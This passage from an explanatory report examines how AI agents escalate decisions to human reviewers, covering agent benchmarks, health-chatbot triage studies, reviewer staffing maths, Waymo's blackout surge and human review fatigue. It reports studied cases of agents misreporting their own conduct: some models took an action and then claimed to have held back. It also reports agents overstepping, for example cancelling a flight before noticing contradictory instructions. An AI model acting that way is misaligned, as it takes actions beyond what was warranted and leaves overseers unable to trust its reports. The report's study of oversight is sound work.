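Shaikh also tested the approach on 257 programming tasks, with a small model that could hand over to a larger one. The estimate correctly ranked a run that would succeed above one that would fail 51% of the time at the start of the runs, little better than chance, and 76% of the time at the end. Briefly, in the middle, the small model was more certain in failing runs than in successful ones. The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, so handing over the other 43 would not have helped, whatever the timing. The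 test covered one pair of models and no human reviewers, so it is better evidence about the estimate than about the value of asking a person.

### Do agents ask when they should?

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* tests agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that the agent can fill only by asking. A database task might ask for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Most gaps become apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it could only read the task.

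The four models tested solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when given all the missing information. When they had to ask for it, the best score was below 40% on the database tasks and about 10% on programming tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14% of the gaps in the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 often noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

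The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward for each relevant question and a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about noticing missing information. The evidence is limited because the researchers set aside only 30 tasks of each kind for testing.

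Every task in this benchmark requires a question, so it cannot show whether an agent would avoid asking when nothing is missing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, the agent should act. The other version has a single change, such as a missing detail or two conflicting records, that means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always stops gets every pair wrong.

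Each pair of tasks had one version where the model should act and one where it should stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. On average, models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop. Doing well on one kind of task did not mean a model did well on the other. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 91.7% of the tasks where it should act and 43.6% of those where it should stop, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.5% and 79.0%.

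Models were no more careful when a task involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, than when it only required a report. Some cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have stopped, models took the action, or delivered the report, and then claimed to have held back. A company should therefore check the log of an agent's actions rather than rely on the agent's own account of whether it stopped.

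In tasks where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, 74% of failures came after the warning had appeared in a tool's output. Giving such an agent more information may not help, because it doesn't act on the information it has. A fixed rule or separate checker that reads the same output could catch some of these cases.

A company can make similar pairs from its own records, for example an invoice with the supplier's usual bank details and the same invoice with new ones. Error rates on these pairs are not a good estimate of error rates in daily work, because half of the test cases need a human, compared with perhaps 3% in practice. But the pairs will show whether the agent notices the one fact that determines whether to ask, and the company can run them again whenever it changes the model.

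### Chatbots as triagers

Health chatbots face a choice like the ambulance crew's when a user asks whether to see a doctor. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service in January 2026. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as race, sex and whether a friend had offered an opinion. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately.

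ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged the patient in 83 of 128 responses about people who could have stayed at home (64.8%), but sent none of them to an emergency department.

The 64 emergency responses came from only four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses. The results are good evidence that the chatbot repeatedly underestimated this kind of asthma attack, but they don't measure how often it misses emergencies in general.

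The result also depends on how researchers ask the question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same four emergencies, without the 16 variations. Under-triage was 17% with the original prompt. It rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might describe them and let the models answer freely. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with a single letter.

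All the free-text answers that counted as under-triage told the patient to see a doctor soon, and many gave conditions for going to an emergency department. For ketoacidosis, the answers typically advised checking glucose and ketones now, getting seen today, and going to an emergency department if the readings were high. This was scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed some of the answers also disagreed with the original study that the asthma cases were clear emergencies. Each format produced new answers, so the comparison cannot separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring. But a company that tests its agent with multiple-choice questions should not assume that the error rate will be the same when the agent writes freely or can ask a question first.

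Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a friend's opinion could also sway ChatGPT Health. In borderline cases, its recommendation changed in 13.3% of responses when the message included such an opinion, and in 3.3% when it did not. An agent that pays invoices needs a similar test, such as sending it an email that says a supplier's new bank details are routine.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots more often made the opposite kind of error, recommending care that was too urgent. This accounted for 763 of their 786 errors and occurred in about 60% of responses for patients who were not emergencies. The other 23 errors were under-triaged emergencies, 5.5% of the 415 emergency responses, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%.

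Weilnhammer and colleagues also asked the chatbots to rate their confidence. The chatbots reported high confidence 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 missed emergencies, so escalating every response with less than high confidence would have caught none of them.

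## Working out how many escalations the staff can take

Reviewers can decide only so many cases in a day, so a company has to check that its escalation threshold doesn't produce more escalations than they can handle. If it does, cases wait, reviewers hurry, or the agent ends up acting alone on cases it should have passed on.

### From escalations to reviewers

Suppose each review takes five minutes. Under the two readings of the 35% limit on over-escalation, the example agent could escalate either 3,680 or 438 cases a day. Reviewing 3,680 cases takes about 307 hours (3,680 × 5 / 60), more than 38 people can do in an eight-hour day. Reviewing 438 takes about 37 hours, which five people could just manage.

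Those five reviewers would be busy 91% of the time, which leads to long waits because cases arrive irregularly. If only five cases arrive in one ten-minute period, the reviewers are idle for part of it, and they cannot use that time when fourteen arrive in the next.

Singh and colleagues describe review with a standard queueing model, in which cases arrive at random, review times vary at random, and the next free reviewer takes the next case. If λ cases arrive each hour and each of k reviewers can decide μ an hour, the queue stays under control only when

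λ / (k × μ) < 1

The average wait before a review starts is then

average wait = C / (k × μ − λ)

where C is the chance that a new case finds every reviewer busy. Writing a for λ / μ, the average number of busy reviewers, this chance is

C = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)! + B), with B = (aᵏ / k!) × k / (k − a)

This is the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing. With 438 cases spread over eight hours, λ is 54.75, μ is 12 and a is about 4.6.

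| Reviewers | Time busy | Chance of waiting | Average wait | Average wait with 20% more cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 79% | 9 minutes | Grows all day |
| 6 | 76% | 44% | 1.5 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 7 | 65% | 23% | 0.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

With 20% more cases, about 526 arrive and five reviewers can decide at most 480, so at least 46 remain at the end of the day. An average can also hide long waits. Even with six reviewers on a normal day, about one case in ten waits more than five minutes, and with five, about half do. These are long-run figures. With five reviewers, waits would be somewhat shorter if each morning started with no backlog, because the queue takes hours to build up.

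Large teams need proportionally less spare time. If 42 reviewers shared the 3,680 cases, they would also be busy 91% of the time, but the average wait would be under a minute because somebody would soon be free. A company should therefore avoid splitting its reviewers into small groups with separate queues, unless the cases need different expertise.

### How often deployed agents escalate

Few companies publish an escalation rate. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026) gives a rate of 32% for customer-service chats handled by AI agents on the software company's platform. At that rate, 10,000 chats would produce 3,200 escalations, which would take staff about 267 hours at five minutes each.

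The figure comes from businesses that used agents every month from February 2025 to April 2026, so it leaves out any that tried an agent and gave up. It also doesn't show whether the agents escalated the right chats. Salesforce counts 7 in 10 chats as solved without human help, but the index does not explain how it distinguishes these from chats where the customer stopped trying.

The rate held steady while the number of chats agents handled grew 170-fold. Whether this gave staff more work depends on who would otherwise have handled the chats. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index Second Edition* describes the same growth as a rise in the agents' share of service sessions, which suggests agents took over many chats from staff. A team that used to answer every chat and now answers 32% of them has fewer chats, though probably harder ones. But if a company gives an agent work that nobody did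 before, such as checking every old invoice, every escalation adds to the staff's workload.

### Choosing cases when reviewers are short of time

When the staff cannot review every case above the cost-ratio threshold, the company should send them the cases where a review helps most. These may not be the cases the agent is least sure about. Suppose the agent is wrong on 30% of blurred documents and reviewers are wrong on 28%, while for disputed refunds the figures are 12% and 2%. Reviewing 100 documents prevents two errors and reviewing 100 refunds prevents ten, so the refunds should come first.

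Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that this ranking is best when a human can take only a fixed share of cases. The company sorts the cases by how much more accurate the human would be than the AI system, then works down the list until it has used up the human's share. Their proof treats all errors and all reviews alike. If they differ, a company can rank cases by the expected saving per minute of review:

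saving per minute = (agent's chance of error − reviewer's chance of error) × cost of an error / minutes needed

By this measure a ten-minute review that saves $30 on average ranks below a two-minute review that saves $10.

The last case that staff have time to review sets the threshold. Wu and colleagues' rule sends a case to a human only if the gain in accuracy exceeds a "shadow price", which reflects how scarce the human's time is. This price also helps with hiring decisions because it measures how much an extra review would be worth.

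The next table shows how the number of reviewers affects missed cases in the running example. It keeps the agent's ability to tell cases apart fixed and changes only the threshold. Each row has enough reviewers to keep the average wait under two minutes. At $5 for a five-minute review, each reviewer costs $60 an hour, or $480 a day, including time spent waiting for cases. The last column shows the added reviewer cost per additional case caught, compared with the row above.

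| Escalations a day | Hours of review | Reviewers | Caught | Missed | Cost per additional case caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 438 | 37 | 6 | 156 | 144 | – |
| 568 | 47 | 8 | 180 | 120 | $40 |
| 1,210 | 101 | 15 | 240 | 60 | $56 |
| 2,210 | 184 | 25 | 270 | 30 | $160 |
| 3,680 | 307 | 41 | 285 | 15 | $512 |

The first row shows the danger of choosing a number of escalations without checking how many cases the trigger can catch. Together, the two limits require the agent to catch 285 cases with 438 escalations, but with its present signal it catches only about 156 and misses nearly half.

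If an error costs $100, the company should employ 15 reviewers. Employing only six would save $4,320 a day in wages, but the agent would miss another 84 cases, which would cost $8,400. Increasing the number from 15 to 25 would cost $160 for each additional case caught, so it would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than $160.

Protecting rare cases can also take much more review. In Singh and colleagues' tests, setting a separate cut-off for each class sent 38.3% of cases to a human, compared with 12.5% for a single cut-off. When a review team is too small, they suggest raising the permitted error rate until the escalations fit. The statistical guarantee still holds, but it is weaker. A company that has promised a client a 5% miss rate cannot raise it to 10% without telling the client, even if it is short of reviewers.

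### Raising the threshold as the queue grows

A fixed threshold takes no account of how busy the reviewers are at the moment. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best rule for a language model that shares a limited pool of experts. The model should escalate when the expected cost of its error is higher than the cost of the review plus the congestion that the review adds. In the notation of the cost-ratio rule, it should escalate when

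q > (R + added cost of congestion) / E

Suppose a review costs $5, an error costs $100, and each minute a case spends in the system costs ten cents. The reviewers together finish one case a minute. With no cases waiting, the threshold is close to 5%. If 29 cases are already in the system, a new one takes about 30 minutes to clear, which adds $3 and raises the threshold to 8%. If more cases arrive after it, it delays them too, so the threshold should be higher still.

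Saketos and colleagues used 50,000 medical exam questions to compare an escalation rule that takes the experts' queue into account with one that ignores it. Taking the queue into account brought no benefit when the experts dealt with each question before the next arrived, but it was essential to keeping costs low when they were slower and a queue built up.

Their system also has to estimate how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, using only cases that an expert has finished reviewing. If the model happens to get its first few answers right at one confidence level, the system may overestimate the model's accuracy there and stop escalating those cases. It then receives no more evidence that could correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. The system therefore escalates unfamiliar kinds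 of case more often at first, and less often once enough reviews have shown that the model handles them well.

The rule is limited by its assumptions that experts are always right and that the difficulty of one case is unrelated to the difficulty of the next. In a real surge, many cases may be difficult for the same reason. If the agent's error rate is estimated from ordinary days, a longer queue will make the agent keep more cases just when it is wrong more often than estimated.

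A moving threshold is also unsuitable for some decisions. A company can reasonably let the agent decide more late-fee cases itself when reviewers are busy, because it can refund a wrongly charged customer later. But it should still require human approval for large refunds, however long the queue is.

### Caps on review time

Some companies may prefer a fixed limit, such as sending 10% of decisions to humans. Wu and colleagues enforce such a limit with a counter. For a 10% share, the counter rises by 0.9 whenever a case goes to a human and falls by 0.1 whenever the AI system keeps one, though never below zero. The higher the counter, the larger the expected gain in accuracy over the AI system must be for the next case to go to a human.

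The counter keeps the share of decisions sent for review close to its target over the long run, but the queue can still grow too long for staff to manage on a given day. If the agent makes twice as many decisions, staff have twice as many to review.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, instead limits the total time that reviews require. If V is the number of items to review, L the time each one takes and C the reviewers' available time, proper review is possible only when

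V × L ≤ C

A rise in either volume or review time can push the workload past this limit. If the example agent starts handling complicated insurance claims and the average review goes from five minutes to eight, 438 escalations take 58 hours instead of 37. A company that monitors only the number of escalations would miss this increase in hours.

Naito argues that when the workload grows by a percentage each year and the staff by a fixed number of people, hiring can only delay the point at which the work exceeds what the staff can do. At 30% annual growth, doubling the staff delays that point by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the workload delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps far more, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. An agent's workload can grow much faster than 30% a year, and if it doubles every month, doubling the staff delays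 that point by only one month.

The argument is strongest where anyone can add to the workload. Naito's examples include patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the rise to drafting with AI. A company that runs its own agent, however, can decide how many cases the agent takes on. It should set the agent's workload partly by the time available for review, and delay giving it new kinds of work until reviewers can handle the escalations.

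### Kaiser Permanente's hospital alerts

Kaiser Permanente, an American health care provider, chose an alert rate to suit its staff before it introduced the Advance Alert Monitor. Every six hours, the system estimated each hospital patient's chance of deteriorating over the next 12 hours. If the estimate was 8% or more, a nurse checked the patient, followed by a doctor.

*Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016) describes the pilot at two hospitals. At the 8% threshold, sensitivity was about 25% and specificity about 98%. Staff had to evaluate 10 to 12 patients for each one who would deteriorate, which the clinicians considered an acceptable workload. One of the project's working groups focused on the threshold and the work it would create. For two weeks before the launch, the alerts went by phone only to selected senior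 doctors, so they could see which patients the system would flag.

The system missed about three quarters of deteriorations, but staff and families could still call the response team as before, so the alerts could only add to the cases found. An agent's trigger may be the only route to a human, and then the company cannot accept such low sensitivity just because it suits the reviewers.

According to *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*, Kaiser Permanente removed the alerts from ward staff's screens when it extended the system to 19 more hospitals. Instead, nurses working remotely check the patient's records and then contact the hospital's response team. Kaiser Permanente says these nurses handle more than 16,000 alerts a year across 21 hospitals, or about two a day at each hospital.

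Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time in-hospital alerts associated with lower patient mortality* reports that fewer patients died with the system in place. AHRQ, the US government's health care quality research agency, also lists fewer admissions to intensive care and shorter hospital stays among the results. These outcomes suggest that a trigger with modest sensitivity can be valuable when people have time to respond to every alert. They don't show that 8% was the best threshold, because they reflect the remote nurses and response teams as well as the alerts.

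Staff can make this kind of choice more easily if they see the full range of options. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, a study of children's intensive care, plots the number of alerts per patient per day against the share of serious deteriorations that had an alert in the previous 24 hours. It also tests a pause after each alert before the system can send another about the same child. A company can draw the same curve from its labelled cases to show reviewers how many more cases the agent would miss if it sent them 100 fewer escalations a day.

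### When the escalations arrive together

If the example agent's escalations were independent of one another, a threshold that averages 438 a day would produce between about 398 and 478 on 19 days out of 20. Six reviewers, who can decide up to 576 cases a day, would rarely fall far behind. But if a bank changed the layout of its statements, and the agent became unsure about all 500 cases a day that include these statements, escalations would jump to more than 900. Over 300 would still be waiting at the end of the first day.

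Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a surge of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat an unpowered traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

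Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but that its cars had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and the assistants took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

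Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per vehicle. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, describes the total as more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but Waymo's figure is for stops, not vehicles.

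The delays affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo. SFCTA reports that Waymo's cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

The Erlang formula could not have predicted these waits from the number of requests on a normal day, because it assumes that cases arrive independently and a single power cut gave hundreds of cars the same problem. It also assumes that a long queue does not create more work, but Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some stuck taxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have had to move one car before another could leave. Waiting is normally the cautious choice for a car that is unsure, but it became dangerous when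 many cars did it together.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That may be plenty when a few cars need help at once. After Waymo's cars met thousands of dark traffic signals in one day, Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, since the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and most of the harm came from delays in answering the cars' requests for help.

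Waymo responded mainly by detecting such surges sooner and reducing the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now sets off an internal alert. Waymo can also mark a whole region as having no power, which lets the cars proceed with fewer checks, so one decision can replace hundreds of separate confirmations.

This is more efficient than hiring hundreds of assistants for a rare event, but it also means fewer human checks at dark intersections. It is safe only if the assistants were nearly always approving what the car was about to do. Neither of Waymo's accounts gives the approval rate, and outsiders know little about how other companies' cars depend on remote help. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven operators how often humans intervene and reported "a stunning lack of transparency" about their use of remote assistants.

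### Over-triage after a disaster

Trauma surgeons disagree about whether over-triage itself causes more deaths after attacks or accidents that injure many people at once. In 2002 the surgeon Eric Frykberg reported that, across a series of terrorist bombings, more of the critically injured survivors died where over-triage was higher. Patients with minor injuries probably delayed treatment for those in danger. But in 2007 Nathaniel Hupert and colleagues found in a simulation that deaths could rise or fall with over-triage, depending on what had caused it. The number of critical patients relative to the hospital's capacity to treat them mattered more than over-triage did.

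The same is true of an agent with six reviewers. The share of escalations that are needless can rise for several reasons, with different effects:

- **The trigger flags more harmless cases.** An additional 88 a day increases the average wait from 1.5 minutes to about 7, and the cases that need a human wait too.
- **Fewer serious cases occur.** If 50 harmless cases take the place of 50 serious ones, the needless share rises but the wait does not change.
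- **The company lowers the threshold.** Reviewers receive more harmless cases and also some serious ones that the agent would have missed. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how much spare time they have.

The over-escalation rate is therefore a poor warning of overload. Two better measures are the hours of review work arriving compared with the reviewer hours available, and how long the most urgent cases wait.

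Before a surge, a company should also decide what the agent will do with cases that nobody can review in time. The agent could decide late fees itself and mark them for later checking. It should hold payments to new bank details, since a late payment usually does less harm than one sent to a fraudster. Where both waiting and acting could cause serious harm, as with a taxi at a dark intersection, the company needs to stop giving the agent new cases before the queue grows too long for staff to handle. Waymo stopped its service nearly an hour after the requests surged. An automatic limit, such as pausing new work once the average wait passes ten minutes, would not depend on somebody noticing the problem.

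## How well people review when the requests keep coming

People who approve an AI agent's actions one after another often decide cases badly even when they have enough time, which the staffing calculation does not account for. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 testers caught fewer than one in seven of the dangerous commands they saw.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

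Anthropic hired the testers, all professionals, through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

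The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The classifier that checks actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have made almost no difference. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

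Testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Tiredness may not explain the whole drop. People who approve prompts without reading them get through more prompts, so the testers who passed 50 may have included more of these people. Tiredness also can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early.

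The 13.6% may underestimate how often developers would spot danger at their real jobs. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. Each saw only one dangerous command, so nobody could learn from a mistake, and the results can't show whether some people are reliably good at spotting danger. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

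Even so, the classifier caught far more than the testers did. If developers checking their own code caught three times the testers' share, they would catch 41%, still less than half of the classifier's rate. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a trained clerk who spends five minutes on a disputed refund, because that job is very different from answering a prompt in the middle of other work.

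### What users do with real prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review, because most prompts are for safe commands and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything out of habit. To review a plan, they only have to decide whether the agent is about to do what they want, while a permission prompt often requires them to judge a line of code. Many of the rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous, so the 39% is better evidence that users read plans than that they would notice a harmful one.

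Other users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so even an alert reviewer cannot make a good decision from the prompt alone.

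Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been working on riskier systems.

### A simulated day with more to catch

People did better in a study where more of the requests were wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. These included reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

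One group of 34 people had to approve every action, and they blocked 59.6% of the seven that were out of bounds. For a second group of 44, a language model handled some actions and passed on ten, including all seven out-of-bounds ones. These people spent about 12 seconds on each decision, compared with 8 in the first group, but blocked only 53.9% of the out-of-bounds actions. A third group of 35 set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved two thirds of the out-of-bounds actions that came back to them, and blocked about 40% overall. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well the review works.

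Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. Thirty of the 34 people who checked every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. The call was not part of the task, but few travellers would mind it. Excluding that action raises the blocking rates for the first two groups to 68% and 60%. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions rather than code, and answered at most 18 prompts. The study therefore cannot show how much of their better performance came from the larger share of bad requests.

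### Fatigue

Hospitals have struggled for years with staff who stop responding to warnings. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse looking after two patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that intensive-care nurses spend 35% of their working day responding to alarms.

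Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose heart stopped after several low heart rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing the alarms, and US government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

"Alarm fatigue" can mean that staff are too tired or busy to respond, or that they have learned that most alarms don't matter. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the possible causes using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, about matters such as vaccinations and overdue tests, and accepted about 19% of them.

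Clinicians were less likely to accept a reminder when they received more reminders per visit and when more of those reminders repeated earlier ones. Seeing more patients was not associated with lower acceptance. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of acceptance, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% after one more was added per visit. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a further 10% drop. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not fall over time, which suggests that clinicians were not simply growing used to them.

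These are differences between clinicians rather than the results of an experiment, and a clinician can be right to reject a reminder. Still, the differences suggest that a company will gain little by giving reviewers fewer cases if each case comes with several warnings they have seen before.

### Learned expectation

Doctors have good reason to expect warnings to be unimportant. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the heart rhythm alarms in Drew and colleagues' study and found 88.8% false. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) reviewed 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, and classed only 7.3% as clinically relevant.

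A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean a high error rate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of drug alerts. The share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies. Doctors who are right to ignore most alerts may also ignore the few that matter.

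Expectation affects what people find even without a stream of false alarms. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the images they read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 15 of the 50 test cancers (30%). Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 images, half of which showed cancer, in one sitting of about three hours. They knew it was a study, and they missed an average of 12% of the cancers.

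All six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them, so the cancers were visible. Fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists did better when they read 100 images in a row. Reading for a study differs from clinical work, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful when they thought the patients were real.

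Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications on searches for rare targets. When targets were rare, people could distinguish them from everything else about as well as when they were common, but wanted more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory calls this a shift in threshold. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reports that people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that US airport screeners also show the low-prevalence effect.

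The size of the effect is less certain. The shift was larger in small studies than in big ones, which may mean that some studies with weak results were never published. It was also larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Many reviewers of an agent's work get no such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the problem for them.

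Lowering an agent's escalation threshold has the same effect on its reviewers. They have more cases to read and, because positive predictive value falls, more reason to expect each one to be fine.

### Trust in the machine

Automation bias comes from trust in the agent. A reviewer who expects few problems may still look at the evidence, but one who trusts the agent may accept its account instead. If the agent misreads a scanned death certificate as invalid and recommends charging the late fee, a reviewer who reads only its summary will probably agree. One who opens the scan can see the mistake.

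*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on experienced developers who take shortcuts by treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view, an effect known as anchoring.

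The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that better systems can make this problem worse, because people who do less of the work themselves are less able to tell when the system is wrong. A better agent can still do less harm overall. If an agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1% while reviewers go from catching 80% of errors to catching 40%, the share of decisions with an uncaught error falls from 2% to 0.6%.

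Fatigue, expectation or trust could explain Anthropic's results. The experiment cannot separate them because, by the fiftieth prompt, testers were more tired, had seen dozens of harmless commands and had watched the agent work without trouble.

### What the trigger and the reviewers catch together

An escalation prevents an error only if the trigger passes on the case and the reviewer then decides it correctly. If s is the trigger's sensitivity and r is the share of escalated errors that reviewers catch,

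share of errors caught = s × r

Suppose one trigger has a sensitivity of 95% but sends so many requests that reviewers catch only 13.6% of the errors among them. Together, the trigger and the reviewers catch 0.95 × 0.136, or about 13%, of all errors. Suppose another trigger has a sensitivity of only 70% but sends few enough requests that reviewers catch 60% of the errors among them. Together they catch 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%. If 300 cases a day need a human, reviewers correct about 39 decisions a day with the first trigger and 126 with the second.

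The 60% is illustrative, but the comparison also works with smaller differences. In the running example, the lower threshold raises sensitivity from 80% to 90% and adds 1,000 escalations a day. If reviewers caught 60% of the errors escalated to them before the change, they must catch more than 53% afterwards (0.80 × 0.60 / 0.90), or the company will catch fewer errors overall than before.

The reviewers' rate should come from the cases that the trigger escalates, which may be easier or harder than the rest. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, or 14.6%. If the classifier had asked a person about each one instead of blocking it, and people had answered as the testers did, the combination would have stopped 13% of the dangerous commands rather than 89%. People would probably have done better with only the classifier's requests to answer.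 In Yan's study, the model escalated all seven out-of-bounds actions, so the combined rate was the reviewers' own rate of 53.9%. But in both cases, a checker would have prevented much more by blocking actions than by asking people about them.

Weak review also changes the cost-ratio rule. If reviewers only approve or refuse what the agent proposes, a review prevents an error with probability r, so the agent should escalate when

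q > R / (r × E)

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, the threshold for escalating is a 5% chance of error with perfect reviewers, 8.3% if they catch 60% of errors and 37% if they catch 13.6%. At the starting threshold, the 1,210 daily reviews cost $6,050, and the 240 errors among them would cost $24,000 if none were caught. Reviewers have to catch about a quarter of those errors to cover the cost of the reviews.

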